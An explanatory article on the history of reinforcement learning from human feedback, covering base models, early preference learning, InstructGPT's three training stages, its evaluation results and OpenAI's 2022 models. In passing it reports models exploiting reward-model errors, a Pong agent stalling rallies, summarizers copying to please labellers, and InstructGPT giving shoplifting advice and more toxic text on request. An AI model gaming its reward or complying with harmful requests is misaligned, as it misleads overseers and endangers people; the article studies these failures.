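# Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Chatbots, from InstructGPT, BlenderBot 3 and ChatGPT to the Present

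## Base language models, conversation and human preferences before 2022

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce replies that people prefer. People compare replies, a second model learns from their choices to score any reply, and an algorithm then adjusts the language model, by trial and error, towards replies that score well. OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, said it used RLHF to train InstructGPT, announced in January 2022, and the chatbot ChatGPT, released that November. Meta's BlenderBot 3, a chatbot released between the two, also learned from people's judgements, but by a different method. All three began as models that could only continue a piece of text.

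### What a base model does with a question

A base model is a language model that has been trained to predict the next chunk of text, called a token, but not to act as an assistant. Its developers adjust it to improve its predictions on text from the web, books and computer code. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026), a set of lecture slides, puts the usual amount of training text at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. To write, the model predicts one token, adds it to the text and predicts again. It imitates whatever its training text contained, including falsehoods, offensive comments, personal information and faulty code, according to *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023).

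A base model treats a question as the opening of a document and supplies a likely continuation, because nothing in this training marks a question as something to answer. *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT, gives an example in which the prompt (the text a user types in) was "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of 2020, continued with four similar instructions, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. This is a reasonable continuation, since a page with one such instruction could well be a worksheet, but it is useless as a reply. InstructGPT replied that people went to the moon, took pictures and sent them back for everyone to see.

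Base language models often contain the facts needed to answer a question but don't present them as a focused answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares how two models continued the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, plant breeders' rights and the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model from the Allen Institute for AI, gave the name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped. Lambert adds in his slides that this difference is shrinking because developers now choose the data for base models more carefully, especially late in training.

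GPT-3 had other problems besides rambling. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"*, reported that its text could be sexist, racist or violent, and that users had difficulty getting it to give facts instead of making things up. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, called predicting the next word "very different" from safely doing the task a user wants. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), argues that developers had trained language models for the wrong goal for an assistant, so a larger model of the same kind would not necessarily follow instructions any better.

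### Conversation by prompt alone

A base language model can be prompted to reply like an assistant without further training. If the text looks like a conversation between a person and a helpful assistant, the most likely continuation is the assistant's next reply. Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tried this in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Two of them wrote fourteen fictional conversations, 4,600 words in all, in which the assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. They placed these before the user's real question. The model then wrote the assistant's part, and the reply ended when the model produced the marker that opens the human's turn.

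The models often avoided harmful behaviour even though none of the fourteen conversations in the prompt showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request. Larger models produced more toxic text without the prompt, as measured by an automatic detector, but this trend appeared to reverse when the prompt was added. Small models wrote worse computer code with the prompt, while the two largest wrote somewhat better code. In about 6,000 head-to-head comparisons, contractors who chatted with the models seemed to prefer the full prompt to a version with a single conversation. Askell and colleagues left out models with no prompt because they would probably not have kept to the dialogue format or stopped at the end of a turn. The comparisons therefore do not measure the difference between a prompted model and a bare base model.

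The 4,600-word prompt filled more than half of the 8,192 tokens these models could take in at a time, even at one token per word. Askell and colleagues avoided this by training a model to behave as if the prompt were always there. Contractors still preferred the version with the real prompt, though only about 53% of the time.

Ordinary training on the prompt would have had a different effect, which they illustrate with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model given the list as a prompt will predict 64 next. A model trained on the list learns that such lists occur but does not predict 64 at the start of a new text, because training changes its predictions about text in general, whereas a prompt gives it a particular text to continue.

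A more serious shortfall is that a prompted model imitates text about assistants, so it may imply that it can book a flight because an assistant in its training data could. Askell and colleagues found that their prompted models "certainly do fabricate information" in open conversation, and they doubted that a prompt could make a model's output better than the text it had learned from. They wanted an assistant to be honest about its own abilities, which imitating an honest person does not ensure.

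### Learning from examples and from judgements

The alternative is post-training, which is all training after the base model is finished. Its simplest form is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Labellers paid by the developer write good replies to a range of prompts, and the model trains on those replies with the same next-token method as before. Lambert credits this step with teaching the model the format, so that it treats a prompt as something to respond to.

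Imitation has weaknesses, however, which Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). It treats a serious error, such as an invented fact, the same as a trivial one, such as picking a different synonym from the labeller's. It also pushes the model to copy every example, including the poor ones, and it requires someone who can write the examples.

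Judging a reply is easier than writing one. In a comparison, a labeller reads two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers could instead ask for marks out of ten, but Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and that comparisons carried almost as much information. Comparisons also work for tasks that people can't do themselves but can recognise when done well.

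Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. It needs far more trials than people have time to judge, so developers use a reward model to score the replies. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number for a whole reply. Developers train it on people's comparisons of paired replies until the preferred reply in each pair tends to get the higher number. It can then score replies that no person has read.

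In the last step, the language model is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions, which here are tokens. The policy writes a reply to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. The usual algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), described later with InstructGPT. Because the reward model only approximates human preferences, a policy trained to maximize its scores without limit ends up exploiting its mistakes. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty from the score, which grows as the policy drifts from the model it started as. When Ziegler and colleagues weakened this penalty, scores rose and the writing became less natural.

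Lambert describes two advantages of learning from preferences over imitation. The training signal applies to the whole reply instead of to each token, and it includes bad replies as well as good ones, so the model learns what to avoid. The size of the gain seems to depend on the task. Askell and colleagues compared the two methods on nine tests. They found that learning from preferences did clearly better where quality comes in many grades, as with summaries, but made little difference where an answer simply passes or fails, as with code that must run. However, their tests measured how well models pick out the better answer. They expected the advantage to carry over to writing answers but did not test this.

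### From simulated robots to summaries

Reinforcement learning from human feedback began outside language modeling. Lambert traces it back to TAMER, a system in which people scored an agent's actions one by one, but chatbots inherited the version that Christiano, Leike and colleagues described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They trained simulated robots and Atari game players that could not see the score. Instead, a person watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip. With 700 choices, agents on eight simulated robot tasks nearly matched agents that learned from the true score. Choices by real people were sometimes only half as efficient as choices that a program computed from the score, and each human-feedback curve for the robot tasks comes from a single run.

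After 900 human choices, which took less than an hour, a one-legged simulated robot also learned to do backflips and land upright, a behaviour nobody knew how to write a score for. The Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human choices, the agents improved on most of the seven games but never got past the first level of Q*bert. In a failure that foreshadowed later ones, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept up the same rally indefinitely. This happened when the reward model had seen only clips from the start of training, and collecting new judgements as the agent changed prevented it. A year later, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) added human demonstrations to the comparisons, an early form of the combination that InstructGPT would use. The combined method beat pure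 imitation in seven games out of nine.

Ziegler and colleagues applied the technique to a pretrained language model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-2. In one task, the model continued a passage from a book in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. After training on 5,000 comparisons, each a labeller's choice of the best of four continuations, the model wrote text that people preferred to the original model's 86% of the time.

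Summaries went less well because the labellers' judgements were flawed, although the training itself worked as intended. After 60,000 comparisons the models had become "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences from the article and skipped the preamble. Labellers preferred the results to summaries written by people. The researchers suspected that some labellers were checking for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy, and that the models had learned to copy as a result. On one summary task the researchers' choices matched the labellers' only 46% of the time, where chance would give 25% and the researchers matched one another about 60% of the time.

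Stiennon and colleagues returned to summarization with larger models and much closer supervision of the labellers, whose choices now agreed with the researchers' 77% of the time. The models summarized Reddit posts, and readers compared the results with summaries by each post's own writer. Readers preferred the summaries of a model trained on feedback, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), 61% of the time. For a model ten times its size, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Part of the gap arose because the models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries. In a pair of 6.7-billion-parameter models, length accounted for about a third of the difference between training on feedback and imitation. This is the best evidence from before 2022 that comparisons and reinforcement learning can add something to imitation, though for one narrow task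 and not for conversation.

By then, other groups had tried applying human feedback to dialogue. Ziegler and colleagues mention three such projects from 2019. Jaques and colleagues used reinforcement learning on preferences implicit in people's conversations with a model. Hancock and colleagues asked people what the system should have said, then continued with supervised training. Yi and colleagues learned a reward from people, then smoothed it so that they could use supervised training.

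### The narrow and the loose sense of "RLHF"

In the narrow sense, RLHF requires both a reward learned from human judgements and reinforcement learning against that reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) describes RLHF this way and proposes a substitute, direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains the language model directly on human comparisons, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning, so it does not count as RLHF under the narrow definition.

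Used loosely, "RLHF" covers any training on human feedback. Lambert remarks that in casual use the term has become synonymous with several overlapping approaches. For example, he lists Tülu 3 in his book among the models trained with RLHF, but in his slides he names DPO as the method he used to build it. Tülu 3 was also trained with reinforcement learning, but the rewards came from answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a maths problem.

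Some writers also use the term "RLHF" more broadly. *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"* raises the question of whether it is fair to apply the term to reinforcement learning on any kind of overseer's feedback. That would include judgements by AI models, which according to Lambert now make up much of the feedback in use.

Methods that use human ratings to choose what a model should imitate are the hardest to classify. A developer can have a model write many replies, keep those that people rate highest, and fine-tune the model on them. Commenters on Christiano's *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) disagreed about whether this is reinforcement learning. One side pointed out that it pushes the model towards high ratings. The other replied that the model only imitates, and gets no credit for the particular steps that led to a good result.

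Methods less similar to RLHF can also perform well. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), people wrote comments on only 100 summaries, a model revised the summaries accordingly, and the revisions were used for fine-tuning. Readers preferred the fine-tuned model's summaries to human ones 51% of the time, give or take five percentage points. Korbak and colleagues used a learned reward model during the training of the base model, which learned which text scored well without reinforcement learning.

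If "RLHF" refers to both imitation and reinforcement learning, a comparison of chatbots with and without it cannot show which kind of training made the difference. The summary experiment of Stiennon and colleagues is informative because it compared a model trained only by imitation with one that then went through reinforcement learning. Knowing that people rated a chatbot's replies is not enough to classify it; the developer must also disclose how the ratings were used. The developers' report on BlenderBot 3 describes supervised training on human feedback and no reinforcement learning, so it counts as an RLHF chatbot only in the loose sense.

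## How InstructGPT was trained and what each stage changed

InstructGPT is an RLHF model in the narrow sense. Ouyang and colleagues trained it from GPT-3 in three stages: supervised fine-tuning, training a reward model, and reinforcement learning with PPO. They did this at three sizes (1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters), and labellers judged the output of each stage. Their judgements show roughly what each stage added, though the stages differ in more than the training method.

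### Prompts and labellers

Most of the prompts came from customers of OpenAI's API, the service through which developers use its models. Customers typed them into the Playground, a web page for trying out the models, which displayed a notice that OpenAI could use their prompts for training. They were using an earlier version of InstructGPT, trained only on example replies. The labellers wrote the first prompts themselves, because that version did not exist yet and people seldom gave GPT-3 plain instructions.

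Ouyang and colleagues removed personal information from the training prompts, dropped near-duplicates and took no more than 200 prompts from any user. They did not use any customer's prompts for both training and testing. Over 96% of the data was in English. Labellers classed 46% of the prompts in the reward model's data as requests to write something, such as a story or an advertisement. Another 12% were open questions, 11% were requests for ideas and only 8% were chat.

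OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI to label the data, and chose them with a screening test. Candidates marked text as sensitive or not, ranked replies, and wrote answers to delicate prompts. They also listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers did the same marking and ranking, and looked for candidates who agreed with them at least 75% of the time, though this was not a strict cutoff. Choosing labellers this way meant that the researchers' own judgement influenced the training data.

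Labellers put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. These priorities can conflict, for instance when a user asks for something dangerous. Ouyang and colleagues chose the evaluation priorities because they reflected what the team "really care about". They had not changed the training data to match, because that would have meant deciding which requests a model should refuse. The reward model therefore learned a somewhat different standard from the one labellers applied in the evaluations.

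### Supervised fine-tuning on written replies

For the first stage, labellers wrote replies to about 13,000 prompts. Labellers had also written 11,295 of these prompts, and customers had written 1,430. The prompts were less varied than the total suggests, because the researchers often made several training items from one instruction by attaching different worked examples to it. Half of the replies to labeller-written prompts were 18 tokens or fewer, about one sentence.

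Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on this data for 16 passes. After the first pass it was already overfitting, and its predictions of replies it had not seen were getting worse, but people's ratings of its own replies kept improving. How well a model predicts a labeller's exact words is evidently a poor guide to how good its replies are. They therefore used the reward model's scores to choose which SFT model to keep, so the comparisons used to train the reward model also influenced their example of pure imitation.

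PPO also started from a different model than this SFT model, a version of GPT-3 that had gone through the written replies only twice, with 10% ordinary pretraining text mixed in. The "SFT" and "PPO" results therefore do not show the same model before and after reinforcement learning. This probably matters little, since the researchers tried several starting models and found that the choice did not affect the final ratings much.

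### The reward model

The second stage used about 33,000 prompts, four-fifths of them from customers. For each prompt, a labeller rated between four and nine replies, mostly from SFT models, on a scale of 1 to 7 and then ranked them all. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons because a ranking of K replies contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for four replies and 36 for nine. Ouyang and colleagues dropped ties and trained on all the remaining pairs.

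Training a model means adjusting it to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how wrong it is. The loss for the reward model was:

loss(θ) = −(1 / C(K, 2)) × E[log σ(r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l))]

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the reply the labeller preferred (the winner) and y_l is the other reply (the loser). The reward model's score for a reply y is r_θ(x, y), where θ stands for its adjustable parameters. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The logarithm is natural. E means an average over the dataset of comparisons, and C(K, 2) is the number of pairs in a ranking of K replies. Dividing by C(K, 2) stops a prompt with nine replies from counting six times as much as a prompt with four.

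Suppose the reward model gives two replies scores of 1.2 and 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts a 69% chance that a labeller will prefer the first reply. If the labeller did prefer it, the loss for this pair is −log(0.69), or 0.37. If the labeller preferred the other reply, the loss is −log(0.31), or 1.17, and training will push the scores towards each other and then past each other. Equal scores give each reply a 50% chance and produce a loss of 0.69 whichever one the labeller prefers.

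The reward model's loss depends only on the difference between two replies' scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4. Because the zero point is arbitrary, Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the labellers' own written replies scored zero on average. A positive score therefore means that the reward model rates a reply above the average labeller-written one.

In a ranking of nine replies, each reply appears in eight pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model trained on the same replies repeatedly and overfitted within a single pass through the data. They solved this by training on all the pairs from one prompt at once. This also took much less computation, because the model had to process each reply only once.

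OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters for policies of every size. Larger reward models could fit the comparisons better, but their training was unstable and they greatly increased the compute needed for reinforcement learning. The 6-billion-parameter model correctly predicted which of two replies a labeller would prefer about 72% of the time. This accuracy is modest but close to the rate at which labellers agreed with one another, so a much higher score was hardly possible.

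### Reinforcement learning with PPO

The third stage needed about 31,000 customer prompts but no new human judgements. The policy generated 256,000 replies, about eight per prompt.

In each round of PPO, the policy wrote 512 replies to randomly chosen prompts. Another network, the value function, estimated during each reply how good the final result was likely to be. PPO made a reply's tokens more likely if the reply turned out better than estimated, and less likely if it turned out worse. An update based on a few hundred replies can easily change the policy too much, so PPO limits the incentive for large changes. With the setting that Ouyang and colleagues chose, the training objective stops rewarding further change once a token's probability is 20% above or below what it was when the policy wrote the reply.

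PPO makes the following quantity as large as possible:

objective(φ) = E[r_θ(x, y) − β log(π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x))] + γ E[log π_RL(x)]

φ stands for the policy's parameters, which this stage adjusts. In the first average, x is a customer's prompt, y is the policy's reply and r_θ(x, y) is the reward model's score for that reply. π_RL(y | x) is the policy's probability of writing the reply, and π_SFT(y | x) is the fine-tuned starting model's probability of writing it. The logarithm of their ratio is zero if the two probabilities are equal, and it grows as the policy becomes more likely to write the reply relative to the starting model. Multiplying this logarithm by β, which Ouyang and colleagues set to 0.02, gives the KL penalty. The last term, with γ, concerns ordinary text instead of replies and is explained below.

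The penalty can reverse the order of two replies. In an invented example, one reply scores 1.2, but the policy has come to favour it strongly, with a log ratio of 20. Its penalty is 0.02 × 20 = 0.4, which leaves 0.8. A plainer reply scores only 1.0 but has a log ratio of 2. Its penalty is 0.04, which leaves 0.96, so the plainer reply ranks higher. A log ratio of 20 means that the reply is almost 500 million times as likely as before, but this ratio is a product over all the tokens. In a reply of 100 tokens, each token need only be about 22% more likely on average.

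Ouyang and colleagues tried different values of β, which sets the strength of the penalty. People gave poor ratings to models trained with no penalty and to models trained with a penalty 100 times the usual one. The best values were about 0.01 to 0.02.

The last term of the objective trains the policy on text from GPT-3's original training data at the same time. In this term, x is a passage of that text, π_RL(x) is the probability the policy gives it, and γ sets how much the passages count. The researchers added this term because PPO alone made the model worse on several standard tests. They call the variant with this term PPO-ptx, and they use "InstructGPT" to mean this variant unless they say otherwise. They set γ to 27.8 for PPO-ptx and zero for plain PPO. The extra text doubled the training time.

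The last two stages can alternate, with labellers ranking the newest policy's replies and the reward model being retrained on those rankings. But most of the comparisons used for InstructGPT came from models that had not been through PPO.

### What labellers preferred

In tests on prompts from new customers, labellers liked the replies of plain GPT-3 least. GPT-3 did better with a carefully written prompt, the SFT model did better still, and the models trained with PPO did best. Adding pretraining text made little difference to these preferences.

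At the largest model size, labellers preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, plus or minus three percentage points. Giving GPT-3 a prompt with worked examples narrowed the gap, but labellers still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time, plus or minus four points. To find that prompt, two researchers each spent an hour searching for text that would make GPT-3 follow instructions, and they kept the text with the highest reward model score.

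Labellers also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, with or without the prompt. This became the best-known result of the work. The small model could easily win without knowing more, because GPT-3 often did not attempt the task at all, as when it answered the request about the moon landing with a list of similar instructions. OpenAI said the training "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users struggled to bring out with prompts.

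The test prompts could have favoured InstructGPT, because customers had written them for an earlier version of it. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. These were rarely written as instructions, and many were the beginnings of texts for the model to continue. The results were much the same, although the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse on these prompts.

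The contribution of the last stage is best judged by comparing InstructGPT with the SFT model. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT won 73.4% of comparisons with their baseline, the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. Reinforcement learning is only one possible reason for this large margin. The SFT model was trained on 13,000 prompts, mostly written by labellers. InstructGPT's training also drew on rankings of replies to 33,000 more prompts, mostly from customers, and included reinforcement learning on 31,000 customer prompts. It therefore used more human judgement and more prompts of the kind used in the test. A fairer comparison would be with a model trained on the same judgements by a simpler method, such as fine-tuning on the replies that labellers ranked highest. The researchers mention simpler methods of this kind as an alternative to PPO but did not test them.

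Length is another possible factor, as it was in the earlier work on summaries. Ouyang and colleagues did not adjust for it, although their SFT baseline was trained on very short replies.

The choice of training data mattered too. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3 on FLAN and another on T0, two existing collections of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions, using about a million examples from each. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Even the SFT model beat both, though it was trained on about one-eightieth as many examples. Academic collections consist largely of tasks that a program can mark, such as classification and questions with a set answer. Such tasks made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while 57% was open-ended writing and brainstorming.

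The gains seemed to extend beyond the training data. InstructGPT could follow instructions in French and answer questions about computer code, though the training data contained very little of either. The evidence consists of selected examples rather than measurements, and some show mixed results. When asked in Swedish for a story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it wrote the story in English.

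Training InstructGPT took little computing power compared with training GPT-3. The largest GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each equal to a quadrillion calculations per second for a day. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning (PPO-ptx) took 60, about twelve times as much. Together they used less than 2% of the computing power that GPT-3 had needed. These figures don't include the labellers' pay, which Ouyang and colleagues did not disclose.

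### Invented facts, toxicity and bias

Overall preference can hide changes that go in opposite directions. OpenAI published results for four narrower measures at each stage:

| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with invented facts (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Replies suitable for a customer assistant (higher is better) | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |
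| Toxicity score (lower is better) | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |

The first row covers tasks in which every fact in the reply should come from the prompt, such as summarizing an article. Ouyang and colleagues report 21% for InstructGPT instead of 17%, against 41% for GPT-3, and conclude that InstructGPT made things up about half as often. This conclusion is correct, but the whole improvement came from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The SFT models invented facts in only 8% of replies, and the rate was at least twice as high in the models trained further with reinforcement learning. Labellers still preferred the latter. The SFT models may have invented less because they had learned to write short replies, which leave less room for invention, but this is only a guess.

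TruthfulQA shows the opposite pattern, since supervised fine-tuning made no difference and the whole gain appeared after reinforcement learning. The test consists of 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, and it gives credit for answers that are both true and informative. The size of the gain is less certain. In the preprint, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that InstructGPT gave such answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but in the NeurIPS version they wrote only "more often". They thank two of the test's creators for pointing out that automatic scoring had exaggerated the gains. Human ratings showed a small but statistically significant improvement, though the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

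InstructGPT's toxicity depended on its instructions. In the test, a model continues the beginning of a sentence, often an offensive one, and an automatic detector scores the continuation for toxicity. When told to be polite and respectful, the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT scored 0.196, compared with 0.233 for GPT-3. Without that instruction, the two scored about the same, at 0.234 and 0.231. When told to be as biased and offensive as possible, InstructGPT scored 0.400 and GPT-3 only 0.285, because training had made InstructGPT better at following instructions, including harmful ones. Human raters confirmed the first two results. They found the SFT model the least toxic but also liked its continuations least, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that these were often very short or broken.

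InstructGPT showed no improvement over GPT-3 on bias. The researchers measured how evenly each model divided its probability between two sentences that differ only in the group they refer to, such as a mechanic who is "he" in one and "she" in the other. A score of 1 means no preference and 0 means complete certainty. On about 1,500 such pairs, the largest GPT-3 scored 0.41, the SFT model 0.24, plain PPO 0.33 and PPO-ptx 0.41. Fine-tuning had made the models more one-sided, and adding pretraining text in PPO-ptx returned the score to GPT-3's level. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT dropped to 0.24, which is more biased by this measure. However, Ouyang and colleagues found no clear pattern in which sentences the models favoured. The fine-tuned models seemed to be more certain in general, whether or not the favoured sentence was a stereotype.

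### Lost performance and its partial repair

Training on customers' tasks made the models worse at some others. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax", and they worried that a high tax would encourage developers to use more capable models without such training. The scores below are for the 175-billion-parameter models, with no worked examples in the prompt:

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
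|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (questions that need counting or arithmetic) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

On SQuADv2 and translation, most of the performance loss appeared with PPO, and mixing in pretraining text reversed most of it. On HellaSwag, the model trained with this mix scored higher than GPT-3. On DROP, however, most of the fourteen-point loss had already appeared in the SFT model, and mixing in pretraining text recovered only two points. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that "we don't have to compromise on GPT-3's capabilities", which is too strong a claim for DROP. The gap was smaller with worked examples in the prompt, where InstructGPT scored 33.3 on DROP and GPT-3 scored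 35.3.

Some of the loss may come from style. SQuADv2 and DROP score a reply by how closely its words match a short reference answer, so a correct answer in a full sentence loses marks. The published scores do not separate this effect from a real loss of ability.

Mixing in pretraining text worked better than strengthening the KL penalty, which also keeps the policy close to an earlier model. Ouyang and colleagues tested a stronger penalty on the smallest model, measuring the drift from GPT-3 itself. Even with a penalty 100 times the normal strength, scores on DROP and SQuADv2 did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. Pretraining text did not remove the problem either. When they trained the small model with it for twice as long, scores on both tests fell from above GPT-3's level to slightly below it. The text can also bring back undesirable behavior that GPT-3 had learned from it.

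### Hedging, false premises and harmful requests

Some of InstructGPT's mistakes seem to come directly from the human feedback. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, listed the factors involved, and only then mentioned that the pumpkin might break. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their guidelines were partly responsible. They had asked labellers to reward replies that admit uncertainty, so labellers may have favoured hedging in general, and the reward model learned to score hedged replies higher.

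InstructGPT also tended to accept false premises. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, attributed some to experts, and added that none had hard scientific evidence. GPT-3's continuation was no more sensible, but it did not look like a considered answer. The researchers thought this was probably because few training prompts contained a false premise. They expected labellers could greatly reduce both problems by deliberately looking for prompts that trigger them. InstructGPT also did worse when an instruction set several conditions at once, such as to list ten films made in the 1930s and set in France.

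The researchers thought that perhaps InstructGPT's greatest limitation was that it usually did what the user asked, even if this could cause harm. When a user asked how to steal from a grocery shop without getting caught, GPT-3 only listed other questions, while InstructGPT wrote a paragraph of advice. The model behaved this way because the researchers had chosen to put helpfulness first in the training data. RLHF can also teach a model to refuse if labellers prefer refusals, but these labellers had not been asked to prefer them.

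### Whose preferences InstructGPT learned

The reward model learned the preferences of a small group. Of the nineteen labellers who answered a voluntary survey, about three-quarters were under 35 and most had a university degree. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. Ouyang and colleagues point out that they also influenced the results, since they wrote the guidelines and answered labellers' questions in a shared chat room. Customers influenced the results through their choice of prompts. They were not a cross-section of the public, because for most of the project they came from a waiting list that had begun with OpenAI's own employees.

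Labellers also had to guess what other people wanted, because they saw the prompt but not who wrote it or why. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The reward model gives each reply a single score, so it cannot represent two groups with different tastes and instead learns something like an average. Ouyang and colleagues note that an average may be the wrong goal, for instance when a text mainly affects a minority whose members see it differently. To save money, they had only one labeller judge most comparisons, so they could not tell which prompts people disagreed about.

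Ouyang and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether InstructGPT's advantage over GPT-3 came only from learning the tastes of the roughly 40 labellers who produced its training data and judged its results. In the first, new labellers who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original labellers. In the second, the researchers divided the original labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the held-out group, slightly below the 72.4% on the groups used in training.

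These results make it unlikely that the models had merely learned the quirks of individual labellers. They are much weaker evidence about people in general, because the new labellers came through the same two companies as the old ones. Ouyang and colleagues called the test preliminary and said they aimed to show that the method could fit a model to a particular group of people for a particular use.

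### Single prompts instead of conversations

InstructGPT was not designed as a chatbot, and the experiments provide little evidence about conversation. The 8% of prompts classed as chat were usually dialogues that a customer had written out, with a description of the characters, for the model to continue. One typical prompt describes a chatbot called Marv that answers questions reluctantly and sarcastically, then gives a few lines of dialogue and the next question. The model had to write only Marv's next line.

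During reinforcement learning, the policy received a prompt, wrote one reply and got one score. That score did not account for how the reply might affect the rest of a conversation. A clarifying question, for example, may be worth asking because of the answer it brings, but each training episode ended before the user could answer. The guidelines for the final evaluations counted such questions as helpful when an instruction was too confusing to follow, though labellers had to judge them without seeing what followed. The researchers also excluded prompts of more than 1,000 tokens, which left little room for a long exchange.

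The 85% and 71% win rates combine all types of prompt, so they do not measure performance in chat specifically. A model could achieve them and still contradict itself or lose track of the subject after several turns. Outside researchers could not easily check this by repeating the training, because Ouyang and colleagues did not release the code and data needed to reproduce their main results. The published figures also do not exactly describe the InstructGPT models that customers used through OpenAI's API, which OpenAI said it trained on the same human feedback but by a slightly different method.

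## OpenAI's public models of 2022 and how they were trained

The name "InstructGPT" referred to two groups of models. Ouyang and colleagues used it for the models in their paper, which they had trained with reinforcement learning. OpenAI also used it for the models it offered customers through its API, which it trained by a different method. In a footnote to its January 2022 announcement, OpenAI called this method "similar but slightly different" and promised to explain it in a later publication.

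The main text gave a different impression, because OpenAI wrote there that InstructGPT models were now the default on its API and that its "core technique" for training InstructGPT was RLHF. Many people concluded that the API models were RLHF models, and some attributed the models' behaviour to RLHF.

### The model index for researchers

OpenAI gave a fuller account in late 2022, on a documentation page called "Model index for researchers". *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023), a study of summarization, reproduces the entries for text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Both names come from "davinci", OpenAI's name for the largest GPT-3. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the whole series.

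| Model | Starting point | Post-training |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | GPT-3 base model | None |
| text-davinci-001 | davinci | FeedME |
| code-davinci-002 | Descendant of GPT-3, trained on text and computer code | None described |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-003 | Unclear; an improved version of text-davinci-002 | PPO with a reward model |

OpenAI also listed two smaller models, text-curie-001 and text-babbage-001, under FeedME. The index was the first public sign that text-davinci-002 belonged to a newer series, GPT-3.5. Before then, most people who compared davinci with text-davinci-002 to see the effects of instruction tuning didn't know that the two models also differed in their base training.

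Text-davinci-003 was the first model in this series that OpenAI described as trained with PPO. According to the newsletter Why Try AI, OpenAI announced it on 28 November 2022, ten months after the InstructGPT announcement and days before ChatGPT.

### How FeedME works

FeedME, short for "Feedback Made Easy", uses supervised fine-tuning to train a model to imitate replies that people wrote or gave the top rating. Labellers write example replies to a set of prompts, as they did for the first stage of InstructGPT. They also rate the overall quality of replies from existing models, and OpenAI keeps only those that score 7 out of 7.

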